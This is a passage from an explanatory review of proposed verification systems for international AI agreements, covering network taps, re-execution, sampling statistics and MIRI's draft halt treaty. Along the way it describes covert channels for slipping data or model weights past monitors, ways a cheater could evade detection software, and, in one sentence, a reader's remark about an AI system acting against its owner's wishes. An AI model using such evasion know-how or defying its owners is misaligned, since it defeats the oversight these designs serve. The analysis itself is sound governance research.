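Cankaya thinks totals such as the FLOP used in training would reveal too little in this situation. The hardest violation to detect is the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a secret influence campaign, which can happen without changing any total. The system therefore has to capture evidence of every forward pass (one run of data through a model). A language model normally needs one forward pass for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Evidence this detailed should also expose secret training runs and the use of unapproved models.

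The equipment also has to fit existing data centres and use technology already on the market, so that states could install it within weeks or months. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the price of the hardware it monitors.

### From a running workload to a verdict

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre. The chips that process it belong to a sealed group of perhaps a few hundred, which can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. Optical splitters can copy the traffic on these cables for the network taps. The taps receive a single stream of bytes in which the question and answer are mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and engineers' logins.

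Each tap is a fixed circuit that runs no software. It divides the stream into groups of packets and hashes each group without interpreting the contents. Ideally, several taps from different suppliers would compute the same hashes so that each could be checked against the others.

The taps then send the hashes to the verifier. This step poses the taps' greatest risk to the prover, because a dishonest tap could hide stolen information in the timing or wavelength of its signal. The prover's own equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back before sending it on, which removes any hidden pattern. A splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the verifier's device so that the verifier can check that this equipment has not altered the hashes. The prover also recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. Both parties store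 the hashes, which serve as commitments.

The prover keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest listing what each range of hashes covers, such as the answer to a particular request. The verifier need not trust the manifest, because later checks will show whether it is accurate.

At any later time, the verifier can choose hashes at random and send them over a one-way link into a sealed evaluation room inside the prover's data centre. The prover must supply the matching traffic and anything else needed to repeat the computation. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They use different hardware and software, so a single flaw should not affect them all. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and then reruns the declared work.

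Re-execution needs fast commercial chips, which nobody can fully trust. Cankaya's solution is to put a much simpler trusted device in charge of them. It gives the fast chip the inputs but withholds the answer that the prover declared, and then compares the two answers itself. A compromised chip can't copy an answer it never received. (This protection could fail if the prover managed to hide the answer somewhere in the inputs.)

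Next, software checks whether the work followed the rules. The clusters compare their findings and release a result only if the findings match. This result has an agreed format and is as short as possible. If the software finds no violations, the result might list only the hashes that the verifier challenged. Otherwise, it could identify the suspicious ones.

The procedure can also stop early:

- If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright.
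- If re-execution gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the work or its settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate.
- If the clusters disagree, they release nothing, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation.

The verifier's cluster could leak information by deliberately causing a disagreement, which would reveal one bit, a yes or no, about what it had read. The parties would therefore agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

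### Why one failure could be enough

No part of this system is perfectly secure, and Cankaya argues that it does not have to be. The argument uses the idea of a covert adversary, which the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced. A covert adversary will cheat if it can do so secretly, but wants to avoid being caught. It has no reason to cheat when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

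If a state would lose five times as much from exposure as it could gain from cheating, a detection probability above 20 per cent should deter it. Unlike an open attacker, who can try again after each failure, a covert adversary must succeed every time. Even a small chance of discovery on each forbidden job adds up over many jobs, as in the Oxford Martin calculation for a training run split into a thousand parts.

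A state could practise its attacks on a copy of the equipment and use only those that worked reliably. Cankaya replies that the attack would still have to defeat every layer at once, on every attempt, and that the prover would have to make the verifier's devices produce convincing false records, because the verifier would notice if they were switched off.

The inequality depends on the consequences of being caught, which the equipment cannot impose. Even a high probability of detection may not deter the prover if other governments would do little in response, or if the prover believes that a short lead in AI would be decisive. In the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a reader raised another exception, an AI system that acts against its owner's wishes and might not care about being caught.

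### How many checks are needed

The verifier can re-execute only a tiny part of the work in a large data centre. Suppose a share p of the records violates the agreement, and the verifier checks n records at random. Each check misses the violations with probability 1 − p, so all n miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident, the verifier looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

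(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 300 checks find no violations, they put the violating share below about 1 per cent, and 10,000 clean checks put it below 0.03 per cent. If the share were larger, the checks would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

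| Checks, all clean | Violating share is below (95% confidence) | Chance of catching violations that make up 0.1% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

A larger data centre needs no more checks to give the same percentage, because its size does not appear in the formula. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Ten thousand checks would cover one request in 1.7 million. But 0.03 per cent of 17 billion is about 5 million requests a day, far too many if the agreement forbade something that takes only a few hundred.

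The result also covers only traffic that the taps captured, so it excludes data centres without taps and information that leaves a monitored site by another route. A share of records is not equal to a share of computation, because a hidden training run could occupy many chips for weeks and send almost nothing through the monitored cables.

Finally, the calculation assumes that a check always detects a violation. If it detects only a fraction d of them, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). With software that detects one forbidden use in ten, 10,000 clean checks would put the violating share below 0.3 per cent instead of 0.03. A prover that learned to fool the software every time could pass any number of checks. However, the verifier can re-examine stored records years later with better software, and the prover cannot know what that software will detect.

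### The fingerprinting paper

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, specifies the part of the system that captures the traffic in more detail. It describes a Secure Gateway Device for the links between a data centre and the outside world. The device addresses questions 1A and 2A in RAND's scheme.

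Hashing alone would leave the prover many ways to send hidden messages. Every connection has a port number, for example, and whoever opens it can choose 5000 to mean "no" and 5001 to mean "yes". At 1,000 connections a second, this choice would carry about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway therefore overwrites such fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

If either side controlled these random numbers, it could send messages through them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them, so neither side can steer the result. Splitters let both sides check that the gateway used the agreed values.

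The verifier might also try to work out the prover's data from the hashes. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and compare the results with the prover's hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing a hundred packets together.

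No hardware version of the device existed when the paper appeared, only a Python simulation that processed about 39 megabits a second. The researchers estimate that a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips would send out as much as 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second, about 8,000 times the simulation's speed. They argue that a hardware version could keep up because stock exchanges and armies already use network devices that handle 10 to 400 gigabits a second, and an earlier team built a device that removes hidden messages at 100 gigabits a second. They also calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13 per cent of its circuits.

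They estimate that a demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. Storing a year of output from the 100,000 chips would require at most 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, costing about €22.5 million, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. These figures exclude the cost of guards and the evaluation room.

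The paper does not cover how to re-execute the work, judge whether declared work was allowed, guard the building, or find undeclared data centres, all of which a complete system would need. It also places no limit on secret messages sent into the data centre.

Another gap is that the gateway can block the results of hidden work but not the work itself. A prover could run a forbidden computation inside and send out only a short answer. Cankaya's draft adds two possible defences. The verifier could use compute accounting, and it could also fill the machines' memory with random data and ask for randomly chosen pieces within a strict time limit, which would show that there was no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of one group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks hours.

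### Results that vary between runs

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because it rounds the 4 away each time, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, so two runs of the same model can produce slightly different outputs even when nobody cheats.

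If the verifier tolerates small differences, the prover can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with the best statistical checks, the prover could leak about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the prover controls all the outputs and every chip runs at full capacity, but the leak is far larger than any other they found in the gateway.

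*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that most of the variation between runs is predictable. In tests of several model families with two widely used programs on Nvidia chips, repeated runs matched exactly when the chip model, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly during normal use, so the prover would have to record one extra whole number for each forward pass. Runs of some compressed models still differed because one piece of software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

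Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every bit of the results from four types of Nvidia chip. Most of the tests covered separate parts of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and one covered a complete forward pass. If the method works at scale, each side could check the other's chips using its own processors, and rounding errors would be evidence of which hardware and software the prover used. But the program is an unoptimised proof of concept, and a full-sized model would need far more computation.

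A reader of the system draft objected that exact repetition requires every component to behave predictably, including chipmakers' secret software, and that any update could break it. Owners would then have a reason to move even harmless work to unmonitored machines. Cankaya answered that predictable results are already normal for inference and that developers want them anyway, because they make training more stable. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

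### Training is harder to re-execute

Training is harder to monitor than a chatbot's answer, which is a short computation with a clear beginning and end. Each step of training depends on all the steps before it, and the chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside world. The monitored group might have to include the whole cluster, or else taps would have to handle the much faster internal links, perhaps by sampling them at random. Training spread over several data centres is harder still to monitor. Harack and colleagues assume such training will be practical, while Cankaya expects larger clusters to make it unnecessary.

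Cankaya proposes verifying inference first and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. Such an audit can test what a model does, but it may not reveal how the developer trained it or whether other models exist, so it would not be enough to verify an agreement to limit training.

Later work partly avoids the problem by using short segments, as Shavit's design does. *SciCheck* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026) both propose such checks, but they still have to allow for small rounding differences between honest results. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behaviour during training with occasional re-execution, and reports little extra work for the developer on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. These experiments are weak evidence of how the method would perform against a state that is trying to deceive the verifier,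 because the paper aims to make research results trustworthy and its models are tiny compared with those an agreement would cover.

### Guards around the building

A hidden radio or an extra cable would let data bypass the taps. Cankaya therefore requires continuous monitoring of the site's outer boundary, the taps' cabling, everyone who enters and each device they touch. Sensors would also check for suspicious radio and sound signals. Every monitored data centre would need these measures, and a government that refuses foreign inspectors would probably refuse them too.

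Cankaya accepts the burden but argues it is manageable. Guards and inspectors would not have to examine the inside of any chip, the task at which other designs fail, or stop every signal from the prover's machines. Keeping secret channels below a few kilobits a second would prevent the theft of a large model, and Cankaya thinks radio jammers and power-line filters could keep them that slow. Engineers have yet to show they can make such equipment cheaply and in large numbers.

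The evaluation room needs stricter protection because the verifier's computers process the prover's secrets there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks, so it would be easier to guard than a whole data centre. However, a room at every site would create many places where secrets could leak, while a shared room would require the prover to send its data elsewhere.

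Cryptography might eventually remove the need for the room. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that such proofs do not depend on trusted hardware, but identifies the amount of computation they require as the main problem. An existing system needs about 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove one forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Random sampling makes this more practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of the fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to put an upper limit of 0.028 per cent on the violating share. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as long if proving time keeps growing as it has in tests so far. Nobody has yet combined these proofs with an exact imitation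 of how AI chips round numbers.

### Errors that look like cheating

A failed check may result from fraud, a broken part or a mistake in the evaluation software. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but if it routinely excuses faults, the prover can disguise cheating as a fault. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

Suppose the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and one honest record in a thousand fails by accident. The verifier will see about 10 failures a day, and chance will often move that number up or down by three. A prover that violates the agreement in 0.03 per cent of its records adds about three failures a day, too few to notice on a single day. Over several months the excess would become clear, but only if both sides knew the honest failure rate precisely. The 3 ÷ n rule does not apply here, because it requires a result with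 no failures.

Cankaya proposes testing the system thoroughly before an agreement depends on it, to learn which errors are common and what causes them. The two sides would also agree on escalating investigations, much as in the RAND paper, but these must end by identifying either a technical fault or deliberate cheating. The draft doesn't specify what the investigations would involve, which it treats as partly a political question. One reader objected that the rate of false alarms is a property of the detector and limits what any investigation can establish. A cheater could stay within the normal level of errors until the verifier learned to ignore them.

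The objection matters most for rules about how people use a model. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a conversation was part of a fraud or an influence campaign, and Cankaya lists their reliability as an open research question. Checking whether the prover ran an approved model is much more clear-cut, because exact re-execution either reproduces the recorded output or does not. An early agreement would therefore be easier to verify reliably if it limited which models a data centre may run and postponed rules about use until the inspectors' error rates were known.

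## Designs for a halt: MIRI's draft agreement and similar plans

The draft agreement by researchers at MIRI would make verification easier by forbidding so much that inspectors have few permitted activities to tell apart, rather than by postponing the hardest rules. States would stop building more capable general-purpose AI, gather their AI chips at sites that inspectors can watch, and switch off any chips whose use nobody can check. Inspections would rely mostly on people and cameras at first, and better devices could take over later.

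### A simple and an advanced route to each goal

MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published by Scher and Thiergart in November 2024, catalogues methods for three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and showing that the results of a model evaluation are authentic. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheating party is a government with ample resources. They argue that where the ideal technology does not exist, the parties can often compensate by giving inspectors more access.

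The simple way to verify chip location is to let foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This could begin immediately. Under the advanced method, a chip would prove its location by replying to signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply received 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The owner would not have to admit inspectors and would reveal only the chip's rough position. Like any attestation, this would fail if the owner extracted the chip's secret key.

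To rule out large training runs, the verifier would check only the sites that could support one. A simple way to make a site unable to support one is to slow the connections between groups of chips. For example, engineers could join 128 chips with fast links but give the group only a slow link to everything outside. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, the group needs to send out only about one megabyte a second. But if several such groups trained a model with 100 billion weights together, each would normally have to send about 200 gigabytes of corrections at every step. Over a link that carries one megabyte a second, each step would take more than two days, and 10,000 steps would take over 60 years.

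Bandwidth limits may not work for long. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that distributed training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth developers previously needed. The same saving would cut the 60 years in the illustration to less than eight months. The paper proposes bandwidth limits only alongside mechanisms that track or cap total compute. The advanced routes are guarantee processors, like those in the flexHEG studies, and re-execution in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a guarantee processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

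To trust an evaluation, the verifier must know that the developer supplied the right model and that the test measures something useful. Confidential computing could keep the test private and confirm that the tested weights match those in use. If access can replace technology here too, a simpler option is for evaluators to work on the developer's premises and see more of its secrets, though neither approach would improve a poor test.

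Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, although most of the mechanisms in their catalogue need years of research. Verification at short notice would therefore require governments to grant inspectors a great deal of access.

### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could cause human extinction, and want states to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their treaty would set low limits on computation.

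The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, in which each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the detailed rules. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit its code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would accept only training methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

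A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each and had published the weights of many of them. States cannot recall those weights, but they could limit how much anyone improves the models.

### Gathering the chips

Governments would have to bring every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Chips would count as a group if they were in the same building, were joined by fast links or worked together on one job. Each government would give the technical body a register of locations, chip types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

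Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips as the threshold because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than hobbyists spend, and would take two years to perform the banned amount of computation.

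They would register the largest clusters first. The times below assume that each H100 runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, half its peak speed in a low-precision number format.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

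The plan accompanying MIRI's draft agreement aims to find all but the largest clusters by about the time each could first complete a forbidden training run. It allows two years for finding the smallest, but the treaty text gives governments only 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. An honest government could easily miss the legal deadline, and its rivals might mistake the delay for concealment.

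Inspectors would also track new AI chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could cap yearly production so that no member stockpiles chips for a sudden race.

### Checking use, and switching chips off

At declared sites, the technical body could combine resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-execution. It could also limit the speed of the chips or the links between them, to make training harder while leaving inference possible. If it judges the available methods cannot show that certain chips obey the rules, their owner must switch them off. Inspectors, or another method the body approves, would then continually confirm that the chips stay off.

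Verifying that chips are off is far easier than identifying a workload. A verifier who expects no computation does not need to convert energy into FLOP, the step that makes RAND's power sensors so imprecise. Koopmanschap and Barten put the consumption of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. Even with a poor meter that missed 1 per cent of that, only 100 chips could run unnoticed, and they would need 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and generators and check that nobody had removed any chips. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

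But a government that decides to break the agreement openly can switch the chips back on, and 100,000 H100s would pass the threshold within three hours. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they judged monitoring feasible enough to justify keeping the chips for safe uses. Governments that want more protection could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's clusters.

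The council's rules are a more immediate weakness. Each member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could apparently block an order to switch off its own chips.

### Research bans and challenge inspections

Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict research, because a cap on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer four years from now could match the capability of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today using about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP (10^24 ÷ 3^4). Sixteen H100s, the largest group allowed outside a declared facility, could do this in about nine days.

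States would monitor or prohibit work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. They would leave alone research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it did not advance general abilities.

To check the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in the restricted fields and track where they work now. They would also place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. There is a precedent for managing such a group. From 1994, an international centre gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge. Inspectors at approved training runs could provide further evidence, since the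 use of a method not on the approved list would suggest forbidden research.

This is still the hardest part of the draft to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an attempt to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Inspectors could not find such a project by counting chips, so they would depend on the researchers' colleagues, informants and intelligence services.

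If a member had credible evidence of a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the two states with the most chips could block inspections of their own territory. The other side would have to rely on its own intelligence, and could treat the refusal as grounds for suspicion.

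### Three plans with higher limits

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, takes most of its mechanisms from MIRI's catalogue, so its agreement with MIRI is not independent support. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines limits built into the hardware, records of who holds chips and rents computing power, and legal controls on production and export. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also ban the largest training runs, but allow others under licence.

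| Plan | Training banned above | Training needs approval or a licence above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed needs monitoring or a licence above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | No figure | No limit | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s | 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s |
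| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s | 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are those that Koopmanschap and Barten give. They also list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit for the Pause Button, but the plan itself is less definite. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the number as the kind of initial ceiling that would lead to closer scrutiny, and they want an expert panel to revise whatever limit the parties choose. (Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers.)

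Scher and colleagues would forbid the opening example's run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the two licensing plans would allow it with permission. The two licensing plans also set very different limits on computing speed. If these limits apply to a single data centre working at half its full speed, the largest allowed under *A Narrow Path* would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and the largest allowed under *Keep the Future Human* would need less than eight months.

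According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only MIRI's draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. They find that neither the Pause Button nor *Keep the Future Human* includes measures for detecting hidden data centres.

### Are stricter rules easier to verify?

A halt is probably easier to verify than a licensing system inside a known data centre. A regulator that licenses a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP has to confirm its size, check that the developer trained the model it described, and judge the results of safety tests. Under a halt, any run that large is a violation whatever its purpose, so RAND's question about the properties of a declared model is largely irrelevant. The verifier can also use cruder tools, such as restricting the fast connections between thousands of chips that large training runs need. A licensed developer must keep those connections, so inspectors have to examine the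 workload itself. The threat to switch everything off is also more believable when the agreement already treats most frontier development as illegal.

Inspectors would still have to distinguish some workloads under the draft. Owners may run existing models, inspectors must assess training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the technical body can grant exceptions to the ban on larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues did not think it was clear that running the models of August 2025 could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If later models can do substantial AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, which they expect to be more intrusive and possibly infeasible.

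A strict compute limit makes verification harder outside known data centres. A hundred H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days, while reaching 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes 100,000. A verifier enforcing the lower limit must therefore look for clusters a thousand times smaller, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. At 2025 prices, 100 H100s cost about $3 million, so many companies and nearly all governments could afford a forbidden run.

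More countries would also have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China pact without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They propose denying AI chips and manufacturing equipment to states that stay out, and using sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone working towards superintelligence. With a higher limit, fewer countries could break the agreement, at least until better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

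The choice therefore depends on where cheating is more likely. A halt is suitable if inspectors already know about nearly all the chips. If many are missing, its simple rule gives strong assurance about declared sites but little about undeclared ones, where a careful violator would work.

### Would governments accept a halt?

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They say the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' technological lead, risk exposing secrets, and harm industry and financial markets. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would accept these drawbacks, because governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an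 extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI surpassed people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and a leader who believes the risk is much smaller has little reason to sign.

Another objection is that governments could wait for clearer signs of danger. Scher and colleagues reply that no method reliably predicts when dangerous abilities will appear. They add that once a dangerous model exists, states must control its use as well as further training, and that while governments wait, chips spread and some states may build secret facilities. This is a good argument for early preparation but a weaker one for an immediate halt, since a licensing plan could also register chips and build up an inspectorate.

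Critics also worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled a working superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer, could have unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers, control by several states and openness about how officials use the system. But the draft lets the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, change the treaty without the consent of other members. Smaller countries would give up AI development, with no veto over later changes, in return for security and continued access to AI chips. The council might later admit more states.

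Scher and colleagues outline a staged path so that governments can make progress before the political will for a full agreement exists. The stages are a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, trials of verification methods, and finally the full agreement. The two governments had barely started on this path at the time of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. If progress is slow, better algorithms may force negotiators to set lower thresholds than those in the draft.

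## Which facts each design checks: compute totals, chip location, workloads, model identity

Nearly every design requires a verifier to know where the AI chips are, but researchers disagree about how much the verifier must learn about what they compute. In the table, a fact is "main" if the agreement's rules would be about it, and "partial" if the verifier learns it only in some cases or uses it mainly to support another check. Each entry also names the layer or tool that supplies the fact.

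| Design | Compute totals | Chip location | Workloads | Model identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Main: chip records and re-execution | Partial: directory of owners, inspections | Partial: training only | Main: hashes of weights, matched to a training transcript |
| Wasil and colleagues | Main: energy estimates, inspections | Main: satellites, customs data, inspectors | Partial: company visits, notices from chips | Absent |
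| Scher and Thiergart (MIRI's catalogue) | Partial: re-execution, guarantee processors | Main: visits and cameras, or signal delays | Main: slow links between chips, re-execution | Partial: matching tested weights to those in use |
| FlexHEG studies | Main: signed receipts | Partial: register of devices | Main: guarantee processors | Main: receipts tied to exact weights |
| Baker and colleagues (RAND) | Partial: power sensors with re-execution | Partial: tracking from the factory, informants | Main: chip certificates, network taps, re-execution | Main: chip certificates, re-execution |
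| Harack and colleagues (Oxford Martin) | Partial: compute accounting | Partial: chip registry, inspected sites | Main: hash commitments, neutral data centre | Main: hash commitments, neutral data centre |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI's draft) | Main: declarations, resident inspectors | Main: chip register, gathering of chips | Partial: training or inference, from inspectors and off-chip devices | Partial: code and data of medium-sized runs |
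| The three plans with higher limits | Main: caps and licences | Partial: registries or production tracking | Partial: inspectors or hardware limits | Partial in *Keep the Future Human*, through proof of training; otherwise absent |
| Cankaya | Partial: accounting methods still in preparation | Absent | Main: network taps, re-execution | Main: re-execution with the declared weights |

The table has no row for Shih and colleagues because they start with a claim and then choose the evidence for it, so the facts they check depend on the claim.

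Designs that make model identity one of the main things they check rely on hash commitments or signed records that devices make while the chips are working, which an inspector who arrives later cannot recreate. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is the only design that does not check chip location. When a reader objected that the system needs chip tracking that both sides trust, Cankaya agreed but considered the solutions more political than technical.

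All the designs count chips or computation in some form. Baker and colleagues prefer this to counting other ingredients of AI because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space.

### How Koopmanschap and Barten coded eight proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories under their three tasks, which concern monitored chips, new chips and hidden chips. They put a dot wherever a proposal included at least one measure from a category. The dot totals are as follows.

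| Proposal | Preventing escape (15 categories) | Preventing uncontrolled acquisition (11) | Detecting hidden capacity (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Scher and Thiergart | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Aguirre | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Baker and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Harack and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Scher and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 6 |
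| Total | 56 | 34 | 30 |
| Share of possible dots | 47% | 39% | 47% |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that preventing escape receives the most attention. Their totals support this, but partly because they split that task into nearly twice as many categories as the search for hidden capacity. As a share of possible entries, the two tasks are level, and measures to control new chips are the least common. Measures to find hidden capacity are also unevenly spread, since two proposals have none and the other six have 30 of a possible 48.

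A dot shows only that a design includes a measure. So satellite images count as much as the RAND paper's whole on-chip layer, even though the paper treats them as a supplement. The up to a hundred separate measures in MIRI's catalogue are represented by just 24 dots.

Some of the codings are debatable:

- Wasil and colleagues have no dot for on-chip mechanisms, although one of their methods is a chip that sends a notice when someone uses it for an unauthorised purpose.
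- Baker and colleagues have none for offline licensing or financial intelligence. They describe licences as one way to lock chips that break the rules, and they list financial audits among their supplements.
- MIRI's draft has no dot for inspections of chip factories, although Article VI would have the technical body monitor production from fabrication onwards. The article leaves the methods to an annex, so the omission is defensible.
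- The draft does have a dot for restricting outsiders' access to cloud computing, which the commentary on Article VI mentions only as a possible further step.

Changing all of these would raise the total for preventing escape from 56 to 58 and the total for acquisition from 34 to 35, so the overall pattern does not depend on them.

The coding is less informative about which facts a verifier would learn. Only four of the 15 categories for preventing escape produce technical evidence of what chips compute: on-chip mechanisms, off-chip mechanisms, cryptographic proof of training and re-execution. These four account for 15 of the 56 dots. Most of the others give inspectors access, limit the hardware or require someone's permission. Some, such as developer licences, are measures a government applies to its own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would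 check each other's enforcement of these measures.

### How much detail the evidence needs

Cankaya's case for detailed evidence begins with the rules that governments might want. Cankaya imagines an agreement with four that need robust verification:

1. Developers keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, readable by people.
2. Developers report models during and after training, with hash commitments to the intermediate versions and their data.
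3. Nobody runs a model that is not on an approved list, even inside a company.
4. Nobody uses AI for listed purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.

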